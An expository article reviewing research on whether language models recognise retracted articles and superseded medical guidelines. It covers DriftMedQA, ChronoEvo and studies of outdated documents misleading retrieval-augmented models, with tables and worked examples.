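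Models are also poor at identifying the source of advice. Tan and colleagues wrote conversations in which a doctor applied a guideline recommendation, then asked eight models to identify the recommendation and name the guideline. GPT-5 identified 79% of the recommendations but named the right guideline for only 30%. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 90% and 13%. Identifying the recommendation was easier because it appeared in the conversation and the guideline's title did not. But a model that cannot name the guideline will often be unable to give its publication date or determine whether a newer one has replaced it.

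### Retracted articles

Superseded advice often carries no notice that it has lapsed. When a journal retracts an article, usually for serious errors or misconduct, it does so publicly. Retracted articles are therefore a useful test of whether models recall a withdrawal that was clearly announced.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models on 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. Thelwall gave the models each article's title and abstract, without web access, and asked whether it had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 (18%) as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B 19 (12%). All three missed the same 125 articles.

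The models had learned something about retractions, though. All three identified the same 14 articles as retracted, when less than one such agreement would be expected by chance. When Thelwall gave them the full text of articles that had not been retracted, they wrongly called one retracted in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers. But they could not reliably identify why an article had been retracted, and often made up the reasons. One model wrote a whole retraction notice for a sound article, naming a journal that had never published it.

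The results may understate what the models had learned. The models often answered "no", saying that the abstract did not mention a retraction, which suggests that they were searching the text they were given instead of recalling what they had learned. An abstract written before the retraction would not mention it. Three articles in the comparison set turned out to be retracted, and their titles began with "RETRACTED". Given the full text, the models recognised them in eight of nine attempts.

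## Rejecting the old advice and adopting the new in full

People often ask a chatbot whether advice they have already heard is correct, for example "My textbook says to keep blood sugar between 80 and 110 in intensive care. Is that right?" A model that can state the current target may still answer yes. TempoMed-Bench could not detect this, because its questions put the old and current recommendations side by side.

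Two other benchmarks come closer to testing whether models reject the old advice and adopt the new in full. DriftMedQA gives models one recommendation at a time to accept or reject. GPT-4o accepted 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the wrong ones. ChronoEvo gives models an old recommendation and the new evidence, from which they must write the updated version. The best model identified 98% of the changes but included every important detail in only 78% of its answers.

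### Accepting or rejecting a single recommendation

For DriftMedQA, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, took 195 recommendations from guidelines on HIV and diabetes that were current in February 2025. For each one they wrote a counterpart that contradicts it, and they treated this invented counterpart as the outdated version. They made five kinds of change:

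| What they changed | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who the advice applies to | 22 | Adults under 60 / adults under 70 |
| Diagnostic thresholds | 42 | HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of at least 6.5% / at least 7.0% |
| How care is delivered | 32 | Lifelong monitoring / short-term surveillance |
| Strength of the advice | 53 | "May consider" / "should recommend" |
| Treatment | 46 | Metformin / a newer class of diabetes drugs |

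A language model, Qwen2.5 72B, then turned every recommendation into 11 short patient stories. One was neutral, and each of the other ten included something that can sway a doctor's judgement, such as a patient's own diagnosis, a preference for leaving things as they are, or the patient's income or ethnicity. That made 195 × 2 × 11 = 4,290 scenarios, half with the current recommendation and half with its counterpart.

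Seven models had to accept or reject the recommendation in each scenario. The table shows five of them, with two simple strategies for comparison. The upper limits are calculated from the paper's ranking, which places the last three models no higher than Qwen on the average of the two scores.

| Model or strategy | Accepted current advice | Rejected invented advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 39.5% | 65% |
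| Qwen2.5 72B | 92% | 27.8% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | At most about 57% | 63% | 60% or less |
| Gemma 2 27B | At most about 52% | 68% | 60% or less |
| Ministral 8B | At most about 40% | 80% | 60% or less |
| Accepting everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Much of the difference between these models is in how readily they accept any advice, right or wrong. GPT-4o accepted 90% of the current advice and 60.5% of the invented advice, a gap of about 30 percentage points. Ministral rejected the most wrong advice, but it also rejected most of the current advice, and its gap was 20 points at most. All seven models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best models of 2026 would do.

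The paper appeared in the proceedings of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, in November 2025. By then Wu and colleagues had renamed the benchmark ConflictMedQA. The scores above come from the preprint. The published abstract gives the same numbers of models and scenarios, but it uses "incorrect" for the wrong recommendations, which is more accurate than "outdated", the word in the preprint's abstract.

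### What invented advice can show

Invented counterparts make the test easy to interpret because only one recommendation in each pair can be right and the two differ in a known way. The results show whether a model has learned a recommendation precisely enough to object when someone presents a wrong threshold or drug as correct, which matters to patients wherever the mistake came from.

The results do not show that models keep following old advice. GPT-4o could have learned the blood sugar target of 80 to 110 from decades of guidelines, but not the invented recommendations. It may not have learned the relevant medical details, or it may tend to agree with whatever a story presents as the plan. Real superseded advice could be harder to reject because it is familiar, or easier because of recent warnings against it.

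GPT-4o did much better with the real old recommendations in TempoMed-Bench. The two tests cover different advice, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but outdated advice is probably easier for a model to spot when the current version is next to it. A patient who asks about one recommendation doesn't supply the current version for comparison.

### Accepting both versions

Wu and colleagues also measured how often a model contradicts itself. They paired each scenario containing current advice with the matching scenario containing the invented version, and calculated:

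conflict ratio = pairs in which the model accepted both versions / pairs in which it accepted at least one

If a model sees ten pairs and accepts both versions in five, only the current version in four, and neither in one, its conflict ratio is 5/9, or 56%. GPT-4o's acceptance rates imply a ratio between 51% and 67%, depending on how often it accepts both versions of the same pair.

A low ratio does not by itself show that a model knows the right advice. A model that always accepted the wrong version and rejected the right one would score 0%, and one that decided by coin toss would average 33%. Ministral's ratio of 34% was the lowest of the seven models.

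Average ratios were highest for changes in how care is delivered (55%) and in treatment (53%), where accepting both the old and the new advice makes less sense. Pairs that differ only in strength therefore don't seem to explain the contradictions, though a doctor could reasonably agree with both "may consider" and "should recommend" for the same patient.

### Training a model to prefer the current advice

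Wu and colleagues tried two remedies, retrieval and preference fine-tuning. For retrieval, they built a library of the 195 current recommendations and gave the model the two that best matched each scenario. These included the right one 92% of the time. The library contained no old advice, so finding the right recommendation was easier than it would be on the web.

Preference fine-tuning is further training on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. The researchers used a common version called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example has a question, a chosen answer that endorses the current advice, and a rejected answer that endorses the invented version. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

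loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − ln(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and p₀ is the same probability for the original model. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a given change in the probabilities changes the loss.

At the start of training, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 1 the bracket becomes ln 2 + ln 2, or 1.39. This raises σ to 0.8 and lowers the loss to 0.22.

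Training on ordinary text makes old advice less likely only by adding text with different advice. DPO directly makes the rejected answer less likely. This suits guideline reversals because the trainer knows exactly which answer the model should stop giving.

The researchers could use DPO only on three small models, because they had no access to GPT-4o's weights and limited computing power. They trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. The table gives conflict ratios for two of the three:

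| Remedy | Llama 3 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| Retrieval alone | 70% | 40% |
| DPO alone | 43% | Below 34% |
| Retrieval and DPO | 26% | 10% |

Retrieval helped every model accept current advice, but it made these two worse at rejecting invented advice. Perhaps they treated a retrieved recommendation on the same topic as support for the one in the story, even though a threshold or drug differed. After DPO, retrieval reduced contradictions instead of adding to them. Combining DPO with retrieval also gave all three models their best average scores.

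With DPO alone, training continued until each model could tell the right version from the wrong one in all 195 pairs. Llama still contradicted itself on the patient stories almost as often as before. It had memorised the answers but often failed to apply them when the recommendation was part of a patient's story.

The combination's good result also depends on favourable conditions. The stories were new to the models, but the recommendations in them, including the invented ones, were the same as in training. A hospital that wanted similar results would have to list every piece of superseded advice it cared about and train again after each revision. It would also need to check that the training had not made other answers worse, since the test covered only these 195 pairs.

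### Writing the updated recommendation

DriftMedQA requires only a yes or no answer. Zeng and colleagues set a harder task in ChronoEvo, an October 2026 benchmark built on real changes to recommendations. They had GPT-5 compare the full texts of 379 pairs of successive guideline versions and extract the changes. GPT-5 then checked each of the 1,849 changes against both texts, and the benchmark uses the 1,709 that passed.

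Most of the changes are not reversals. The largest group is 541 additions to a guideline. The new version withdrew a recommendation without replacing it in 75 cases and restricted a recommendation to fewer people in 65. These two groups come closest to reversals and together make up 8% of the benchmark.

For each change, a model gets the topic, the old recommendation and passages from the new guideline, with the year of each version. It then writes the updated recommendation. GPT-5 grades the answer on three points:

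- **Recognition:** the answer reflects the direction or main meaning of the change.
- **Clinical correctness:** the answer is consistent with the new recommendation.
- **Full incorporation:** the answer includes every clinically important part of the change, such as who it applies to, the dose, the threshold and the strength of the advice.

### One change and five answers

Here is a constructed example in the same format, based on the change in blood sugar targets for intensive care:

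The old recommendation, from 2008, was to keep blood sugar between 80 and 110 mg/dL in critically ill patients. The new guideline, from 2026, recommends starting insulin when blood sugar reaches 180 mg/dL at least twice within 24 hours and aiming for 140 to 180 in most patients. A target of 110 to 140 is acceptable in selected patients if doctors can achieve it without significant low blood sugar.

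| Answer | Recognises the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Start insulin when blood sugar reaches 180 at least twice in 24 hours, and aim for 140 to 180 in most patients. For selected patients you can aim for 110 to 140 if you can avoid significant low blood sugar." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Aim for 140 to 180 in most critically ill patients." | Yes | Yes | No |
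| "Aim for 110 to 140 in critically ill patients." | Yes | No | No |
| "Aim for 140 to 180 in most patients, but 80 to 110 after surgery." | Yes | No | No |
| "Keep blood sugar between 80 and 110." | No | No | No |

The second answer leaves out when to start insulin and the exception for selected patients, but a doctor who followed it would treat most patients correctly. The third answer also leaves something out, and the omission makes an exception look like the general rule.

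The fourth answer mixes old and new advice. The Leuven trial would make it easy to believe, but NICE-SUGAR contradicts it. The last answer is outdated and just as wrong, but it is easier to catch because a doctor who has heard of the change will notice that the answer doesn't reflect it.

### How the models did

Zeng and colleagues tested 14 models and analysed Qwen3 4B, a small open model, in the most detail. The table shows results for six of the 14 models, in per cent.

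| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2 | 89.2 | 75.9 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.0 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |

Zeng and colleagues emphasise the gap between recognition and full incorporation, which was 20.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.3 for Qwen3 4B. Larger models in the same family scored higher overall, but the gap did not shrink by a statistically significant amount.

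Some gap is inevitable, because fully incorporating a change is a stricter standard than recognizing it. If a recommendation has five important parts and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all five right only 77% of the time. Consistent with this, Qwen3 4B was less likely to incorporate a change fully when the new recommendation was long. The prompt also asked for a concise answer, which encourages a model to leave things out.

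The results for clinical correctness are more worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong in 8.4% of its answers, or about 144 of 1,709, even though it was given the relevant passages of the new guideline. In real use, a model could also fail in other ways, such as by finding the wrong guideline.

GPT-5 extracted the changes, verified them and graded the answers, so a weakness in GPT-5 could affect all three steps. GPT-5.6 Sol regraded Qwen3 4B's answers. It agreed with GPT-5 on full incorporation 88.5% of the time and found almost the same gap, 31.4 points. But the two graders come from the same company and may share weaknesses, so a check by doctors was more informative.

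### Incomplete and wrong answers

Two surgeons graded 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's grades, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged that 277 answers (92.3%) recognised the change, 238 (79.3%) were clinically correct and 156 (52.0%) fully incorporated the change. GPT-5 gave full marks for incorporation to 57.3% of the same answers. The researchers included extra cases of certain kinds, such as replacements, so these percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark.

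Of the 144 answers that the surgeons judged incomplete, 61 (42%) were also clinically wrong. The other 83 were consistent with the new advice, like the second answer about blood sugar. By GPT-5's grades, 22.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were incomplete, and at most 8.4% of all that model's answers can have been both incomplete and wrong, so at least three in five of the incomplete ones were clinically correct.

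An incomplete answer can still cause trouble later. "Aim for 140 to 180" is good advice for most patients, but a doctor who sees only that may not realise that another target is acceptable for some. This matters more if the doctor is writing the hospital's protocol than if they want a quick reminder.

### Which changes left old advice behind

Keeping old advice was a much smaller problem than leaving out new advice. Only 5.9% of Qwen3 4B's answers wrongly kept something that the new guideline had superseded, while 41.5% were incomplete. Old content survived most often in these kinds of change:

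| Kind of change | Answers that kept old content | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strength or certainty of the advice | 16 of 149 | 10.7% |
| Extension to more people | 11 of 104 | 10.6% |
| Restriction to fewer people | 6 of 65 | 9.2% |
| Addition of new advice (for comparison) | 16 of 541 | 3.0% |

The counts are small and are calculated from the published percentages, but the pattern held after Zeng and colleagues adjusted for the length of the recommendations, the similarity of their wording and the years between versions. The odds of keeping old content were 4.4 times as high for changes in strength as for additions (95% interval 1.8 to 10.5). Changes to procedures also had higher odds than additions. Additions are an easy comparison, though, because they leave little old advice to keep.

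This is probably because these revisions change only a small part of the recommendation. Suppose the American heart attack guideline limited beta-blockers to patients with an ejection fraction below 50%. The drug and timing would stay the same, and only the description of the patients would change. A model that reused the old sentence would get nearly every word right but still recommend the drug to people who gain little from it.

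Qwen3 4B recognised 94.5% of replacements but fully incorporated only 41.1%, the lowest share for any kind of change. It fully incorporated 72.0% of removals, the highest share, perhaps because there is no new treatment to describe. This is mildly encouraging for guideline reversals, since many of them only involve stopping a treatment. The differences across all 12 kinds of change could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the difference between replacements and removals remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

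### Telling the model to prefer the update

If a model keeps old advice because it gives that advice too much weight, an instruction might help. Zeng and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3 4B with the same documents, but added a prompt telling the model to put the updated evidence ahead of conflicting or outdated advice.

| Share of answers | Standard prompt | Told to prefer the update | Difference in points (95% interval) |
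|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 90.8% | 91.7% | +0.9 (−0.4 to +2.3) |
| Clinically correct | 80.2% | 82.6% | +2.4 (+0.7 to +4.0) |
| Fully incorporated the change | 58.5% | 59.3% | +0.8 (−1.1 to +2.7) |
| Kept outdated content | 5.9% | 4.3% | −1.6 (−2.6 to −0.6) |
| Mixed old and new advice | 4.5% | 2.7% | −1.8 (−2.7 to −0.9) |

The instruction added only a few words to the prompt, but it removed about a quarter of the cases of outdated content and two fifths of the mixed answers, and made about 41 more answers clinically correct. It hardly affected full incorporation, which is unsurprising. Most incomplete answers left out part of the new advice, and an instruction about which source to trust does not cover including every dose and exception. Prompting for each of these might work better, but this was not tested.

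The experiment tested only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger models may respond differently. The instruction also works only if the model is given the update, and a search system sometimes retrieves the old document without it.

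## When retrieval returns an outdated document

Search systems often fail to distinguish old guidelines from new ones, and a model that gets only the old one tends to follow it, even if it would have answered correctly without the document. In a September 2026 experiment, a single outdated sentence led two small models to change about a third of their correct medical answers. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the document, they changed about 70%.

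### Why search ranks two editions almost equally

Many retrieval systems search by meaning instead of exact words. A program turns each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same with the question, and the system returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common:

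cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

This invented example uses an embedding with only three numbers, which represent how much a text concerns intensive care, how much it concerns blood sugar, and whether it mentions a low target (−1) or a higher one (1). The numbers in a real embedding don't have such simple meanings.

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to "What should blood sugar be in intensive care?" (4, 4, 0) | Similarity to "Should blood sugar be 80 to 110 in intensive care?" (4, 4, −1) |
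|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 guideline, target 80 to 110 | (4, 4, −1) | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| 2026 guideline, target 140 to 180 | (4, 4, 1) | 0.985 | 0.939 |
| Page on feeding in intensive care | (4, 1, 0) | 0.857 | 0.844 |

The search correctly ranks the page on feeding last, but the first question doesn't contain the answer, so it doesn't favor either guideline. The second question is worse because it mentions the old target and so matches the old guideline better. Someone who has learned the old advice and wants to check it may therefore get the old guideline, which confirms it.

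*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same point about a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, measured the effect on pairs of short, non-medical statements. Contradictions had an average similarity of 0.812 to the original statement, and rewordings had 0.800. Yadav concludes that contradictions are closer to the original than rewordings are. A difference of 0.012 is too small to show that with 22 contradictions and 32 rewordings, but the results do suggest that similarity cannot separate the two. Yadav also makes a product meant to solve this problem.

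Sometimes a new edition adds advice on a point the old one didn't cover. Huang and colleagues give an example from the thyroid cancer guideline of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. The first 2025 version added that radiation or drug treatment may be the best first step for some patients whose cancer is invading nearby organs or growing fast. Version 5 from 2024 did not include this advice, and a doctor who got that version would have no way to tell that it was missing.

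The old edition can still mislead a model that also sees the new one and the dates of both. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 10,000 questions about facts that had changed on Wikipedia. The prompt gave the current date and each document's date, and told the model to prioritize the most current information. Outdated passages next to current ones still reduced performance by at least 20%. When the search found only outdated passages, the models often gave confident wrong answers, whereas with no passages they tended to admit that they didn't know. The models were from 2024, and the largest had 70 billion weights, so newer ones may do better.

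### One outdated sentence against a correct answer

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) asked how often an outdated document makes a model give up a correct answer. They collected 317 reversals from official sources, with 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policies. Each reversal has a question, the current and old answers, and a short document supporting each answer.

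They call a correct answer "poisoned" if it becomes wrong once the model sees the outdated document. The poisoning rate is:

P = (1 / |E|) × Σ 1[aᵢ ≠ yᵢ], summed over every question i in E

E is the set of questions the model answered correctly without a document, and |E| is the number of questions in that set. For question i, aᵢ is the model's answer after seeing the outdated document, and yᵢ is the current answer. The expression 1[aᵢ ≠ yᵢ] equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree.

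For example, Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, answered 51 of the 87 medical questions correctly without a document, so |E| is 51. With the outdated document and a neutral prompt, it got 19 of those 51 wrong, so P = 19/51, or 37%. The other 36 questions are excluded because the model got them wrong without a document.

Ahmed and colleagues varied two parts of the prompt. The heading above the document either gave just its year or also called it the "most current" documentation. The prompt also either contained no instruction or ordered the model to follow the document if it conflicted with what the model had learned. The counts below are calculated from the published rates:

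| Heading | Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B (51 questions) | Llama 3.1 8B (53 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year only | None | 19 (37%) | 16 (30%) |
| "Most current" | None | 31 (61%) | 18 (34%) |
| Year only | Follow the document | 38 (75%) | 35 (66%) |
| "Most current" | Follow the document | 39 (76%) | 35 (66%) |

The first row is the best evidence that outdated documents mislead models, because the prompt did not tell them to trust the document. The rates of 66% and 75% partly measure how well the models follow instructions, since the prompt told them to trust it, although a good assistant would at least mention the conflict. That instruction is realistic, because a hospital that builds a chatbot on its own library may want answers from the library rather than from the model's memory. Without the instruction, the false "most current" label also misled Qwen considerably but made little difference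 to Llama.

Each document gave only a year and a recommended approach, without the reasons, references and publication details of a real guideline. Those details might help a model recognise an old guideline, or make the old advice more persuasive. Some of the "old" answers may also still be defensible. Ahmed and colleagues say that the advice to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack to patients whose hearts pump normally has been withdrawn or narrowed, but the main American guideline still recommends starting them.

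### Do stronger models resist?

GPT-5.5, released in 2026, was by far the strongest model in the poisoning tests. It answered 83 medical questions correctly without a document, and an outdated document overturned 74 of those answers (89%). Ahmed and colleagues do not specify which prompt it received, but their appendix includes the order to follow the document as the standard wording for these tests, so GPT-5.5 probably got that order. If so, the 66% and 75% above are the right comparison for its 89%, and there is no published figure for GPT-5.5 with a neutral prompt.

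These are the poisoning rates by subject, all with the order to follow the document (for GPT-5.5, probably):

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

In medicine, the larger models followed the outdated document more often than the smaller ones, perhaps because they follow instructions better. Every model was also more easily misled in medicine than in any other subject, possibly because old medical advice still sounds sensible, while the name of a retired software function conflicts with what else a model has learned about the software. GPT-5.5's results outside medicine come from only 15 to 46 questions per subject, so they are rough estimates.

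Even without any documents, 12 models did worse on recent medical reversals than on long-settled ones. They correctly answered 88% to 100% of the 33 long-settled questions, but only 61% to 90% of the 87 recent ones. GPT-4o got 76% of the recent ones right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 87%. The two sets contain different questions, so the recent ones may simply be harder.

When Qwen2.5 7B got the current document instead of the old one, it answered 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly, including 35 of the 36 it had originally missed. None of the six models tested this way missed a question it had originally answered correctly. Retrieval is useful because models tend to follow the documents they are given, and an outdated document is harmful for the same reason.

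Whether retrieval helps on balance therefore depends on how often the search finds the current document. Suppose it finds the current one in a share r of cases and an outdated one in the rest, and the prompt orders the model to follow what it gets. Qwen2.5 7B answers 86 questions correctly with current documents, about 12 with outdated ones, and 51 with none. Retrieval helps if:

86r + 12(1 − r) > 51, which gives r > 53%

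GPT-5.5 has many more correct answers to lose. It answered 83 questions correctly on its own, presumably out of 87, and kept nine of those correct answers after seeing the outdated documents. Even if it answered all 87 correctly with current documents, which Ahmed and colleagues did not test, the search would have to find the current document about 95% of the time to match the model's score without search. This calculation applies only to questions whose answer has changed, since an old document does less damage on other questions.

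A model may follow a document even after expressing doubt about it. In a separate prompt that included the dates, the researchers asked two small models whether each medical recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen called 86 of the 87 current ones current and 76 of the 87 old ones uncertain, so it could tell them apart fairly well, perhaps just from the dates. But when ordered to follow the document, it still answered 36 of 49 questions wrong after calling the old recommendation uncertain. Llama called every old recommendation superseded, but it also called 39 of the current ones superseded.

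### Changing only the date

For a question about the past, the old document may be the right one. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models take this into account with 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old advice stopped applying. They gave each model the same document, question and answer options twice, once with a date when the advice still applied and once with a date after it had lapsed. They then calculated:

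applicability gap = share of old answers while the advice was valid − share of old answers after it had lapsed

A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. The test also had two versions that stated the validity boundary, one in a sentence and one in a small table. An item on blood sugar might look like this:

- **Dates only:** A 2008 document recommends 80 to 110 mg/dL in intensive care. The date is June 2008 (or June 2015). Which target applies?
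- **With the boundary:** The same text, plus a statement that the recommendation applied until 2009.

| Model | Dates only | Boundary in a sentence | Boundary in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When given only the dates, one large model switched from the old answer to the current one for six of the 50 reversals, and the other for seven. When given the boundary in a table, both switched for all 50. The small models improved much less, so an explicit boundary is not enough for every model.

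The low scores in the first column are partly reasonable. Most advice from 2008 was still valid in 2015, so a model cannot infer from the seven-year gap alone that a particular target has changed. To answer correctly it has to remember the change, and GPT-5's poor results at dating guideline changes suggest that even strong models often cannot. Once the boundary is in the prompt, the model only has to compare two dates. The result therefore shows that large models can use a validity boundary, but the prompt has to include it.

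Ahmed and colleagues also examined the internal activity of the two large models. They ran a prompt with a date before the boundary, copied the activity at the position of that date, and inserted it into a run with a later date. This pushed the model back towards the old answer about as strongly as changing the date in the prompt did. Copying the activity at the document's own date, which was the same in both runs, had almost no effect. Some of the components involved also helped the models compare ordinary dates and check whether a number was above a threshold, so the models seem to treat a validity boundary much like any other comparison.

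### Putting newer documents first

Another approach is to filter out old documents before the model sees them. A re-ranker is a program that reorders search results. Ahmed and colleagues built one that takes the four passages closest in meaning to the question and gives each a score:

score = 0.5 × cosine similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Supersession is 1 if the document explicitly mentions one piece of advice replacing another, and 0 otherwise.

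In a collection that runs from 1986 to 2026, a 2008 guideline with a similarity of 0.82 scores 0.41 for similarity plus 0.275 for recency, or 0.685. A 2026 guideline with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.40 + 0.50, or 0.90, and ranks higher. But a 2026 page on a neighbouring topic, with a similarity of only 0.60, scores 0.80. It would rank above a 2010 guideline that is still in force and matches the question much better but scores only 0.70.

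The researchers tested the re-ranker on a collection with one current and two outdated documents for each question. These are the percentages of poisoned answers without and with it:

| Subject and model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9 → 56.3 | 59.8 → 57.5 |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1 → 52.9 | 49.4 → 50.6 |
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 → 54.0 | 67.0 → 66.0 |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0 → 61.0 | 75.0 → 71.0 |

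With correct dates, the re-ranker reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. Without dates, it made little difference. With wrong dates, it never chose the current document, so it did worse than searching by similarity alone. The percentages match counts out of all 87 medical and 100 legal questions, so they apparently include questions the model would have got wrong anyway and are not comparable with the poisoning rates above.

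More than half the answers were still wrong after re-ranking, even with correct dates. In an idealised test, a rule of preferring the newest document reduced the number of poisoned answers to zero, from 16 of 66 for GPT-4o and 27 of 77 for a Claude model. The difference suggests that the hard part is getting the right documents and dates in a realistic collection.

Correct dates would not be enough to identify the current American childhood vaccine schedule, because a court suspended the newer version and the older one is back in force. Some systems, such as *VersionRAG* (2025), store links between versions as well as dates.

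### Old and new editions of a medical reference

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more realistic test by Google researchers, using whole pages from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that doctors consult while treating patients. Its publisher updates it continuously and produces separate American and international editions of some topics. The researchers compared the American pages from December 2025 with those from September 2026. Of 283 revised topics, 140 had substantive changes in the advice, and these yielded 630 patient scenarios.

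One scenario describes a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of heart disease or stroke over the next ten years. The old page recommended drugs only at a risk of 10% or higher, so it would have advised him only to change his lifestyle. The new page lowers the threshold to 7.5%, so he should start a drug as well.

Seven Gemini models wrote a plan for each scenario. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also compared all the plans, including its own, with the new page and graded them on a four-point scale. Only the top grade counted as adherent. On average, 70.9% of plans were adherent when the models had no outside help. Web search raised this by 4.6 percentage points, and giving the models the new page raised it by 15.0. Giving them the old page lowered every model's score well below its unaided level.

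Web search thus produced less than a third of the improvement that the right page did. The models searched only once per scenario, and Bergamaschi and colleagues note that such a search can miss recent revisions or return older sources. A model that searched again after finding conflicting advice might do better.

A document can also be current but wrong for the patient's country. The researchers built 731 pairs of scenarios from differences between the American and international editions. In one pair, a 46-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke. The American page recommends a statin for nearly everyone her age with diabetes. The international page follows British guidance and does not routinely recommend one at such a low risk.

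The table gives average adherence for both sets of scenarios. Several figures are calculated from the published differences.

| What the models received | Updated American advice | American version of the pairs | International version of the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.9% | 69.2% | 58.1% |
| Web search | 75.5% | 68.8% | 62.3% |
| The right edition | 85.9% | 82.4% | 77.0% |
| The old or foreign edition | Lower than with nothing | Lower than with nothing | Lower than with nothing |

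Without help, the models scored 11.1 points higher on the American versions, probably because they learned from a lot of American text. They sometimes used British terms, such as the emergency number 999, while applying American thresholds. Giving them the right edition reduced the gap to 5.4 points.

Many plans did not follow the advice even with the right edition. Length is part of the reason, because a full page covers many kinds of patient. On a general set of 3,200 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the advice 92.4% of the time with the full page and 96.2% with only the relevant section. In one of these scenarios, a patient has back pain and a weak foot, which calls for an immediate scan. With the full page, the model usually postponed the scan, applying a rule meant for uncomplicated back pain.

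Finding the right page was another obstacle. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could pick up to five of the 354 American pages by title, it found the right one in 97.3% of treatment scenarios but only 56.1% of diagnosis scenarios, because it is hard to look up a disease before identifying it. This library contained only one edition of each page, so the model never had to choose between an old edition and a new one.

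The results depend heavily on Gemini models, which extracted the advice, wrote the scenarios, answered them and graded the answers. The grader agreed exactly with doctors on 89% of 200 AI plans for general scenarios, but the researchers had not validated it on updated or regional advice. They tested only the smaller, faster Gemini models. Other researchers cannot get the scenarios because BMJ's pages are under licence.

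### Doctors with AI help

In the same study, nine board-certified primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 general scenarios. Each physician first worked alone, with ordinary reference works but no AI, then saw a plan by Gemini 3 Flash and could revise their own.

Adherence rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The grade improved in 51 scenarios and got worse in six. The gain was largest in specialist cases, where adherence rose from 30.2% to 60.4%. Most revisions added something the physician had left out, such as a test, a drug or a referral. In one case the AI recommended starting thyroid hormone before a blood test had confirmed the diagnosis. The physician rejected that recommendation but adopted a test from the same plan that the physician had left out.

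The 200 scenarios were not the ones about updated advice, so the improvement does not show that AI helps doctors keep up with changed guidelines. Some of the improvement may also come from physicians taking a second look at their plans, since no comparison group revised its plans without AI. More than half the scenarios were hospital or specialist cases outside the physicians' usual work, which partly explains the low starting score.

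The grading also favours long plans. A physician may deliberately postpone a test until the next visit or spare the patient an unnecessary referral, while a model faces no consequences for listing every option. The same grader rated 163 of the 200 AI plans (81.5%) as adherent, more than the physicians achieved with AI help. Bergamaschi and colleagues rightly warn against concluding from this that the AI is the better doctor.

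### Search tools on TempoMed-Bench

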